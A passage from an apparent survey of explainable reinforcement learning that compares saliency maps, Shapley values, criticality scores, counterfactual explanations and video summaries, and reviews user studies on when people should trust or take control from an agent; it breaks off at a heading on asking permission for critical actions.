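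The result depends on how the researcher hides the information. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that fixed rules such as blurring explore few of the possible changes, and that altering each region separately may produce meaningless scenes. They trained a network to produce a mask for each image so that the agent would choose the same action when it saw only the highlighted regions, and would have no preference between actions when it saw only the rest. (StateMask also trains a mask, but uses it to replace actions at certain steps.) The masked images reproduced the agent's original actions with an F1 score about 30% higher than those of other methods. The hidden pixels still need some value, and because the agents were sensitive to blurring and to zeros, Zuo and colleagues picked a different constant for each game.

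### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input features. If $v(C)$ is the output when the agent knows only the features in the set $C$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. In words, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature $i$ appears, and averages this over every possible order. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.

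Defining $v(C)$ is difficult because a trained policy needs a complete input. *ReShap* (2026) warns that masking the missing features can create states unlike any the agent has encountered, which makes the scores unreliable. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) instead averages the policy over the states the agent visits that share the known features.

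Filling in missing features based on the known ones avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. In one example, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs, which also show the distance to its destination. There are only two signs, one with a right arrow and 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and 2 miles. Either feature is enough to predict the turn, so the arrow and the distance each score 0.25, even though the vehicle uses only the arrow. If the method filled in missing features independently of the known ones, the arrow would score 0.5 and the distance 0. A user therefore needs to know whether a score measures what the policy uses or what would be enough to predict its action.

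### Two robots with the same criticality

The walkway robot that always goes Right ignores its input, so its gradients are zero, blurring the input doesn't change its action, and every Shapley value for that action is zero. Yet at distance 1, one random action reduces its reward by 50 on average.

We can now add a lamp that is red or green with equal chances, independently at each step. It has no effect on the walkway, but a second robot reacts to it. At distance 3, against the wall, this robot's action depends only on the lamp. It goes Left when the lamp is red and Right when it is green. At distances 1 and 2 it always goes Right. The choice at the wall does no harm, because a robot that steps to distance 2 goes straight back.

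Suppose both robots start equally often at each distance. The table gives the Shapley values for the action that each robot takes when the lamp is red:

| Robot | Distance from edge | Score of lamp | Score of distance | Cost of one random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always Right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp robot | 1 | −0.16 | 0.48 | 50 |
| Lamp robot | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0 |

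The lamp's score is negative at distance 1 because a red lamp on its own makes Left more likely, but the robot goes Right. Distance gets some credit at the wall because the lamp matters only there.

The two robots have the same true criticality at every distance and for any number of random actions, since neither ever falls while its own policy is in control. Their safety margins are therefore the same. So a supervisor cannot work out either feature importance or criticality from the other.

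Feature importance and criticality also differ in Pong. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that often won with a "kill shot" its opponent could not return. After the shot, saliency centred entirely on the ball, although neither paddle could now change the result. These frames were among the least critical in the game, so a viewer who took a bright saliency map as a sign of an important moment would be mistaken.

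An input's importance for the action can even be highest where a mistake matters least. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest value, and the values change smoothly with the input. At the point where the agent switches from one action to another, the two have equal values. A tiny change in the input there flips the action, so the input gets a high importance score, but choosing the worse action loses almost no value. Far from that point, the agent's choice may be vital even though small changes in the input would not alter it.

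In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) found this insensitivity in Blackjack. Changing the player's hand by one point usually left the decision to draw or stick unchanged, so the hand had an importance of zero at most steps. They considered this unreasonable, since the hand is crucial to the decision, and preferred a score based on how much the action value changed. But that score can rate a feature as important even when it doesn't affect the decision. In their irrigation example, pests reduce the crop and therefore the action value, but make no difference to how much water the agent should use.

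### Evidence on saliency maps

Saliency maps have been most convincing when an agent relied on something it should not have used. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames to encode the action a strong agent would most probably take. They trained one set of agents to copy the strong agent with these hints, and a control set with random hints. Both sets scored at least as well as human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, because the overfit agents focused on the hints.

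They then showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly judged the control agent to be more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and the share who chose the overfit agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may explain part of the improvement. Even so, students could hardly have discovered the role of the hints from the agents' play alone.

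Criticality would probably not reveal that an agent has overfit to the hints. As long as the hints are correct, an overfit agent can recover from random actions much as the control agent does, so its safety margins look normal. The danger appears only when the hints disappear, and replacing the agent's actions does not test for that.

Saliency maps are harder to use for explaining what an agent is trying to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. One was supported only by more saliency maps from other runs of the game, and the other two by experiments that changed what the agent saw and checked its response.

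Atrey and colleagues ran such tests on versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, they found that a bright tunnel on a saliency map is weak evidence for the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. If the tunnel were bright because agents aim at it, it should stay bright when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the researchers moved it left, even when they moved the ball and paddle with it.

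In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number, a countdown, random numbers or occasional zeros. The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, so the display affected its play. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. A saliency map could therefore show that the score mattered, but not how much harm a wrong score would do.

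Finally, they tested the claim that Amidar agents watch enemies more closely as the enemies approach. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. In ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), so the paper's statement that there was no correlation is a little too strong. The experiment still does not support the claim that closeness causes the saliency.

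These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they do not show that every interpretation of a saliency map is wrong. They do support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by changing the game. Greydanus and colleagues had added the hint pixels themselves, so they had the advantage of knowing about them beforehand.

Research on image classifiers also suggests that saliency maps give people limited help in predicting what a model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new images. Those who had seen saliency maps for similar images were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others and about 50% for guessing. An agent should be harder to predict than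 a classifier, since each of its actions changes what it sees next.

### Attributing the return to features

Some Shapley methods come closer to criticality because they explain the return instead of the action. Beechey and colleagues, who introduced the idea in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), distinguish explanations of the agent's behaviour, of its outcome and of a prediction of that outcome. For the outcome, $v(C)$ is the expected return if the agent sees only the features in $C$ whenever it visits the state being explained, and all features in other states.

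In the road-sign example, the vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the arrow affects the action but has an outcome score of 0. At the second junction, the correct turn returns 9, while the wrong one takes the vehicle off the map and returns −1. Without any features, the vehicle would turn each way half the time, and its expected return would be 4. The outcome scores therefore add up to 9 − 4 = 5.

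One random turn there would also reduce the reward by 5, and this is only partly a coincidence. When the agent observes no features, it picks each action as often as it does overall. So if it does not return to the same state, the outcome scores add up to a one-step criticality in which the random action is drawn according to how often the agent picks each action overall. The vehicle turns left and right equally often, so this matches the uniform random actions that Grushin and colleagues used.

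On the walkway, outcome scores do not match true criticality, which is 50 at the edge for both robots. The robot that always goes Right would still go Right with no information, so its outcome scores there add up to 0. The lamp robot goes Left in about 32% of its steps, so its scores add up to about 32. Outcome scores measure how much an agent benefits from its information, which is useful for deciding which sensors matter, but they can miss the danger of an action the agent never normally takes.

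In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that the method can assign zero importance to a feature that is central to how the environment works, if knowing the feature does not help the agent choose. The distance to the edge is such a feature for the robot that always goes Right.

Scores for predictions can differ even more from the stakes. Beechey and colleagues describe a game of noughts and crosses in which the agent must block its opponent's line or lose. Both sides play perfectly, so every position leads to a draw and has the same predicted return. Every square therefore has a prediction score of 0, even though a random move would lose the game on five of the six empty squares. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, which determine where the agent must block.

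Methods that apply Shapley values to an agent's value estimates score how much each feature contributes to those estimates. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, computes its feature scores from the agent's critic, the function that estimates state value. Such scores are likely to mislead a user who reads them as reasons for the agent's action or as a guide to where mistakes are serious.

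An analyst who wants to know what makes a moment critical could apply the Shapley formula to the criticality score. For the robot that always goes Right, the one-step criticality is 50 at the edge (distance 1) and 0 elsewhere, and it averages 0.8 over all the robot's steps. At the edge, distance would score about 49 and the lamp 0, so the formula would correctly attribute the danger to distance. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in Shapley methods with other quantities, but the ones they propose depend only on how likely the agent is to take certain actions. A criticality score also depends on the consequences of actions, so computing it for many states would require simulation or a good proxy.

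Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute because they require a calculation for every subset of features, and 36 features have almost 69 billion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to estimate the scores instead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 53 states, the estimates came close to the exact values. In versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least 280 billion states, training took about the same number of updates regardless of size.

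That is a large saving, but nobody could check the estimates in the large games against exact values. A low training error there shows only that one network learned to match another's approximation. The large-game results also covered only behaviour scores. Outcome scores are harder because they require estimating the return for every combination of state and known features. Beechey and Şimşek leave user studies to future work.

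### Choosing the moment, then examining the input

Beechey and colleagues criticise critical-state methods for highlighting states without explaining why the agent acts as it does in them. That is true, but feature scores explain one decision at a time and don't show an analyst which decision to examine first. Averaging the scores does not help, because a feature's contributions to the probability of an action average to exactly zero across all the agent's decisions.

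A natural way to combine the two is to use criticality to choose the moments and feature importance to examine the input at those moments. Suppose a third walkway robot goes Right everywhere except at distance 1 when the lamp is red, where it goes Left and falls. One random action there has a true criticality of −50, which alerts an analyst to the fault. Feature importance then points to the lamp. To confirm that the lamp is the cause, the analyst can reload the state with a green lamp and see the return rise from 0 to 100. Criticality alone would have shown her where the robot falls but not why, and she could have spent the day on harmless decisions at the wall if she had used only feature importance.

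Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested a combination of criticality and saliency maps in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They showed participants clips of Pac-Man agents, with or without saliency maps. Some clips came from states that a version of Amir and Amir's method rated as important, and others came from randomly chosen states. Participants who saw the important states understood the agents significantly better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most comparisons, though some evidence suggested they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

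Saliency maps may be more useful alongside information about consequences. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split each action's predicted return into types of reward, and one saw both maps and bars. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. The bars show what the agent expects from each action, so they are closer to criticality than the maps, but the study did not test a criticality score.

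## Showing people what each alternative action would lead to

A supervisor who sees a criticality of 50 at the edge of the walkway knows that a random action there would lead to a much worse outcome, but not that the robot would fall. To show her the fall, a program has to simulate the alternative action and present the result in a form she can follow.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

People often ask for an explanation by naming an alternative. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. A contrastive explanation compares the agent's course with the one the user named.

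To simulate the user's plan, van der Waa and colleagues add a bonus to the agent's action values:

$$Q_{\text{alt}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + Q_{\text{user}}(s,a)$$

The bonus favours the actions in the user's question and shrinks as the simulated agent moves away from the starting state, so the agent follows the user's plan at first and then gradually returns to its own policy. The published formula bases the bonus on the difference in immediate reward between the two actions. On the walkway, this difference is zero until the last step, so the robot would not follow the user's plan. For the robot to follow it, the bonus would have to exceed the difference in action value.

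A program then runs both policies forward in a model of the environment, and classifiers translate the states into terms such as "next to the monster". The basic explanation lists only the consequences unique to the agent's course. At the edge of the walkway, it would omit the fall, because the robot falls only if it goes Left. The user therefore needs the longer version, which lists the consequences unique to each course. Simulating only the most probable course would also hide rare disasters, such as the 1% chance of a crash when a car runs a red light.

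Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave a lot of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the agent. The single actions may also have been too obvious to need explaining.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to turn loosely phrased questions into alternative courses of action. Users can ask for more "aggressive" or "conservative" behaviour without giving numbers, or ask how a simple on-off controller would have performed.

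The evidence that contrast itself helps people is mixed. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had about 50 people use a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a maze. Complete trees gave the agent's action everywhere, while contrastive trees gave it only where it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised. The complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Referring to a second policy takes effort, which may cancel the benefit of a shorter explanation.

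*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports more favourable results for agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals instead of a learned policy. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and people who received them reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who received none. The study used two simple scenarios and measured understanding by asking people how well they thought they understood.

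### Splitting an action's value into parts

Reward decomposition requires the designer to divide the reward into named components. The network then learns a separate action value, $Q_c$, for each component $c$. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The gap between two actions then splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \sum_c \left[Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)\right]$$

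Suppose a car's predicted score is 20 points for moving left and 19 for staying in its lane. The 1-point gap may combine a gain of 9 points for changing lanes with a loss of 8 for leaving the right-most lane, so splitting it into these components can reveal much more about the car's priorities than the total does. Splitting a large gap could show a supervisor whether a mistake would cause a delay or a crash, provided that the designer gave crashes their own component.

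The components can also be something other than rewards. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* describes agents that compute action values from predictions of human-understandable properties of the future, so a user can compare two actions by those properties.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward bars on a simulated highway with 127 people and on Pac-Man with 159. Participants had to work out which rewards an agent valued most. Half saw moments that Amir and Amir's method chose for their large gaps between action values, and half saw moments sampled at random. Within each half, some people saw short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

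The reward bars improved accuracy in both games. Choosing high-gap moments significantly improved accuracy only in Pac-Man, and only for people who didn't see the bars. Overall, people who saw the bars did no better with high-gap moments than with random ones, although high-gap moments may have helped where an agent's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, accuracy was 55% with bars and high-gap moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% with high-gap moments alone. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may suit this task too well. A chart of what an agent expects to earn comes close to showing what it values, but it might be less useful for predicting the agent's next mistake.

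### Playing both courses side by side

COViz, the system that Amitai and colleagues built, shows the alternative as a video. At every step of a simulated drive, it does the following:

1. It saves the state and forces the agent to take its second-best action.
2. It lets the agent follow its policy for seven steps and records where the car goes.
3. It reloads the saved state, takes the agent's preferred action and continues the drive.

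A red rectangle starts on top of the agent's car and moves away as the alternative course diverges. The clip length of seven steps was a compromise for this highway. A shorter clip might end before the two courses separate, while in a longer one, later decisions would have more influence on what the viewer sees.

To pick the most informative moments, COViz compares the agent's value estimates for the last states of the two courses:

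$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $p$ is the course the agent chose, $q$ is the alternative and $k$ is 7. At the edge of the walkway the score is 100, because the robot is safe at the wall on one course and has fallen on the other. At distance 2 the score is 0, because the robot is back at the wall on both courses.

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on two groups of people, who watched four moments for each of three cars and judged which of two rewards the car cared about more. In the first study, with 115 people in the analysis, each person saw one type of explanation. In the second, with 49, each person saw a different type for each car. The share of correct answers was as follows:

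| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. The difference between COViz and the bars was not significant. The bars show what the agent expects to gain, and the video shows how it acts to gain it, so it makes sense that people learned more from seeing both together.

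The other scores are less impressive than they look. The paper describes COViz and the bars as better than guessing but does not give the chance level. If participants had only two options, guessing would be right half the time, and only the combination of the two methods scored higher than that. Septon's participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, and this third option would lower the chance level to about 33%.

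People's opinions did not match their results. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing", and Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload. Participants always saw it after the other two, so fatigue may also have contributed. In the first study, people who saw only the summary videos were the least accurate but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, but a designer who chose an explanation based on what users liked could easily choose the wrong one.

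### Why high-gap moments made poor videos

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments by the gap between action values, as many criticality measures do. But the agent quickly returned to its original path after the forced action, so the courses with and without it looked almost identical.

In a deterministic task, the gap between the agent's action, $a$, and the alternative, $b$, has two parts:

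$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b) = \Delta_k + \gamma^k\left[V^\pi(s^{a}_{k}) - V^\pi(s^{b}_{k})\right]$$

$\Delta_k$ is the difference in discounted reward over the first $k$ steps, and the rest of the gap comes from later steps. Suppose a car earns 8 points for every step in the right-most lane, and a forced move to the left keeps it out of that lane for two steps. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, the gap is 16 and falls entirely within $\Delta_k$. After seven steps the car is back where it would have been, so the viewer sees only a brief move out of the lane.

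COViz's score counts only the difference that remains at the end of a clip, so it finds clips that diverge but ignores anything gained or lost along the way. A detour that uses up expensive fuel but ends in the same place scores 0. This works for choosing videos in which the courses look different, but an analyst looking for serious mistakes needs the full difference. The choice of moment also matters a great deal for viewers. In a repeat of the study with randomly sampled moments, participants shown only COViz or only reward bars did worse than a coin toss when the moments were uninformative.

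The agent recovers quickly because only one action is forced, and Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence instead. True criticality already does this with random actions, but a video's actions need to be chosen more carefully. Two random actions at distance 2 on the walkway usually do no harm, so a viewer who watches one clip will probably see nothing go wrong. Forcing the robot's second choice, Left, twice would always show the fall. A display could show a safety margin by lengthening the forced sequence until the outcome changes and telling the viewer how many mistakes that took.

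An alternative course can also turn out better than the agent's own. Clifford and colleagues simulated alternatives to a run that the best-minus-worst gap had ranked highest in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Several alternatives finished sooner than the original. When they chose the run with their goal-based score instead, every alternative was worse. They consider the second result a better explanation because it shows that the agent was right, but an engineer looking for faults would learn more from the first.

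### Finding actions that would have prevented a failure

After a crash, an analyst may want to know which actions would have prevented it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for changes to the agent's last few actions that avoid the failure. A candidate sequence must work in a replay of the same episode, with the other cars behaving as they did. The search then favours sequences that make few, small changes to the most recent actions and still work when the other cars behave differently. Because these aims conflict, ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce several sequences with different trade-offs.

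In a test on 247 highway crashes, the method changed up to five actions before each crash and found a sequence that avoided it in 89% of cases. Changing a single action at the moment with the largest gap between the best and worst action values prevented only 23% of the crashes, while changing one when the agent was least certain prevented 53%. In a tomato-growing task, changing the action at the high-gap moment saved the plant in 92% of cases, and changing it at the least certain moment never did. A large gap in the agent's own values is therefore an unreliable guide to where a failure could have been prevented.

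On the highway, ACTER's sequences also worked in 85% of simulations with different traffic, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. The paper describes ACTER as the most robust method in both tasks. In its table, however, every method that produced a sequence for the tomato task scored 0, so those sequences worked only in the original weather.

Sixty people then took part in a study of highway crashes. Half saw ACTER's replacement actions, and the rest saw only which action to change. After ten examples, both groups had to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations. They identified the right action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and chose a replacement that prevented the crash in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases. Yet people who had seen the replacement actions found their explanations more useful and were significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

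This result is worrying for anyone who hopes to train supervisors with such examples. It is weaker evidence about reviewing a particular crash, because an analyst would have ACTER's answer for that crash. Gajcin and Dusparic also leave open whether experts would benefit.

ACTER can change continuous actions, such as an amount of water, as well as choices from a list. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also looks for better sequences of continuous actions. It takes its definition from earlier work by Tsirtsis and colleagues, who set a fixed limit on how many actions could change.

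### Decisions that depend on later ones

Sometimes an action makes sense only because of what the agent plans to do later. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) describes a maze in which an agent goes out of its way to pick up a key that opens a door to a shortcut. If a video showed the agent missing the key by one step and turning back for it, viewers would see that the agent was trying to get the key, but not necessarily why.

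Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure the link by forbidding the later decision and letting the agent plan again:

$$\text{link} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$$

$\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the earlier action under the original policy, and $\pi^{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$ is its probability under the new one. The link is 1 if the agent no longer fetches the key once the door is blocked, and 0 if it would fetch the key anyway. In the maze, the first two moves were strongly linked to the ninth, which took the agent through the door.

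This matters for advice. For example, an agent might have two turns and be able to earn 1 point on each by playing safe, for a total of 2. If it instead invests on the first turn, it earns 0.5 and can collect 2.5 on the second, for a total of 3. But if someone persuades it to invest and it then plays safe on the second turn, it earns only 1.5. The far-sighted Pac-Man advice had the same problem, because a short-term player would not follow through on it.

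Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested this on 100 artificial route-planning tasks, in which preparations take a little time and make shortcuts available. When the agent could accept each recommended preparation separately, the worst selections left it worse off than before. Requiring it to accept all or none was safe but brought little benefit unless it accepted a long list. Grouping only linked recommendations was safe and helped even when the agent accepted just a few.

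The measure also works when an agent's planning is hidden, as long as someone can block its options. In a traffic simulation, drivers could take a short main road or leave it for a highway at any of ten junctions. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed the main road after the last junction. Drivers would have done best to leave at the first junction and use the faster highway for longer, but the clearest response came at the ninth, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. This suggests the drivers' routing took little account of distant junctions.

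Unlike COViz, which keeps the policy fixed after the forced action, this method replans, so it needs a planner that can produce a new policy for every blocked decision. If an agent picks up a key that opens two equally good doors, blocking either door alone will not reveal the link between picking up the key and opening a door. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez did not test whether the scores help people understand an agent.

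### Changing the situation instead of the action

Other methods alter the state until the agent chooses a different action. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, the explanation might be a picture of the same road without the pedestrian, where the car would keep going. Like feature importance, this shows what the decision depends on, but not what another action would lead to.

No such explanation exists for the walkway robot that always goes Right, even at the edge, because it doesn't go Left in any state. One does exist for the lamp robot at the wall, where its choice is harmless.

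The altered state may also be impossible to reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for states that the agent can reach in a few likely actions and where it is very likely to choose the other action. A study with 121 people compared it with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to turn one state into another. People who saw RACCER's states predicted an agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The RACCER group was no better at choosing between two agents with different priorities.

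Reachable states take longer to find. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, applied both approaches to an agent that moves bicycles between docking stations. They explained 100 decisions chosen for the large gap between their best and worst action values, which is a criticality measure. GANterfactual-RL needed many hours of training and then took less than a millisecond per explanation, but 18% of its states broke basic rules, for example by putting more bicycles in a station than it could hold. None of the search methods' states broke these rules, but each explanation took between 35 and 191 seconds. That may be fast enough for moving bicycles, but not for warning a driver. Gajcin and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

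The strongest recent result from a study with people comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model that takes the action a user wanted and the state it would have led to, and generates an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand. Agents tried to make coffee in a Minecraft-like world after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, and seventy people had to identify what had changed. Those who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. The group that saw the generated images also reported a lower mental workload.

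The researchers deliberately made these agents brittle, and each failure had a single cause that an image could reveal. A crash that builds up over several decisions would be harder to explain this way. The method also does not check whether the agent would choose the desired action in the generated state. People who saw the images trusted the system more, although the agents had performed badly in all four scenarios. Singh and colleagues hope users could apply what they learn by rearranging the agent's surroundings, but the participants diagnosed the failures without trying to fix them.

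## Using critical moments to decide when to trust an agent or take over

Unlike someone studying a failed episode, a passenger or supervisor has to decide whether to use an agent and when to take control before knowing whether it will fail. Huang and colleagues proposed showing people the agent's critical states to help with both decisions.

### The case for showing critical states

They argue that most states hardly matter, so a user need only watch the agent in the few that its policy treats as critical. The agent may take a wrong action there, treat a harmless state as critical, or have no critical state where she would expect one. Any of these faults suggests that the agent has not learned the task properly, and she can refuse to use it.

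If she finds no obvious fault, she puts the agent to work and watches it. Huang and colleagues divide the states she will then meet into three cases:

- She does not consider the state critical, so she has no reason to step in.
- She and the agent both consider it critical. She has already seen and approved what the agent does there, so she should trust it.
- She considers it critical and the agent does not. She should take control immediately.

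The opening claim holds only for single mistakes, so the walkway robot's critical states would not include distance 2. The later steps depend heavily on the supervisor's memory and judgement. She has approved the agent's behaviour in a few examples and must assume that the agent will behave the same way in similar states. She must also guess from those examples which other states the agent treats as critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this burden and assume that she knows the task well.

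An agent can also play well while misjudging how important some states are, as one of the Pong agents trained by Grushin and colleagues seemed to. Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust such an agent, but they suspect not, because it will probably fail in unfamiliar states. Disagreement with the agent about which states are critical is therefore a reason for caution, but only weak evidence that the agent is about to make a mistake.

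### Two studies of trust and taking control

In the Pong study, most of the 72 participants saw a small set of critical states the researchers put together by hand. One set was entirely correct, and each of the others had a single flaw. A comparison group read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants then rated their trust and said whether they would take control in each of six still positions.

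A wrong action clearly lowered trust, but neither a missing critical state nor a harmless state presented as critical lowered it significantly. With about a dozen people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people who saw these two flaws tended to take control more often (p = 0.11). Even so, the result is awkward for the argument, which relies on people noticing what the agent fails to treat as critical. A missing state is harder to notice than a wrong action because viewers have to think of it themselves instead of seeing it on the screen.

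People also took control when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who saw the correct set said they would take over in a critical position, although they had just seen the agent act correctly in similar ones.

The driving study used two policies and 60 participants. The better policy crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640. The worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled. One group watched each policy drive for a minute, another saw how each policy acted in random states, and a third saw ten of each policy's critical states. To get a varied set, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each.

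Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The three groups also differed significantly in this respect (p = 0.005), which makes the finding more convincing. Stated trust followed the same pattern, but most of those differences were not significant.

The result has two limits. Participants rated how likely they were to take control in still scenes but never had to do so in moving traffic. The test also pooled seven critical scenes, so it doesn't show whether participants were inclined to take control in the scenes where the worse policy failed. Critical states made participants less inclined to take control from either policy, which is a risk with the worse one.

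### Video summaries

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS method shows people short videos of an agent's important moments. It runs the agent through 50 games, scores each state by the gap between the best and worst action values, and keeps a running list of the five highest-scoring moments. Each clip lasts 40 steps, ten of them after the important moment, so most of it shows how the agent got there. Unlike COViz, HIGHLIGHTS does not show what another action would have led to.

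The five most important moments may all look alike, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new moment with the most similar clip in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose which of two Pac-Man agents should play for them, and offered a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with randomly chosen ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline in a user study.

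People's confidence did not track their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly beat random clips, but viewers were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

Picking the better of two agents is also easier than knowing when to take over from one. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) came closer to testing the second skill in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. Their simulated car drove well in three lanes but could only do one thing, such as brake, in the leftmost lane. After watching five episodes, participants looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Some participants saw episodes selected so that a simple model could learn from them to predict the car's actions elsewhere. Among the 160 participants,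 this group did significantly better (p = 0.02). The study did not compare this selection method with choosing critical moments.

### When taking control helps

In the setup that Menkes and colleagues describe, a takeover lasts $h$ steps and has a fixed cost, $c$. If the only choice is between taking over now and leaving the agent alone, it is worth taking over when

$$V^{\text{human}}_h(s) - V^\pi(s) > c$$

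where $V^{\text{human}}_h(s)$ is the expected return if the person acts for $h$ steps and then hands back control.

This condition does not include criticality. Suppose a supervisor takes over for one step at the edge of the walkway and presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Her expected return is 95. If she takes over from the robot that always goes Right, the expected return falls from 100 to 95, even though the criticality there is 50. If she takes over from the badly trained robot that goes Left at the edge, it rises from 0 to 95, even though the criticality is −50.

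A high criticality score marks a decision where a mistake would have serious consequences. To decide whether to take over, the operator also needs to know how likely the agent is to make a mistake and whether she would do better.

### Asking permission for critical actions

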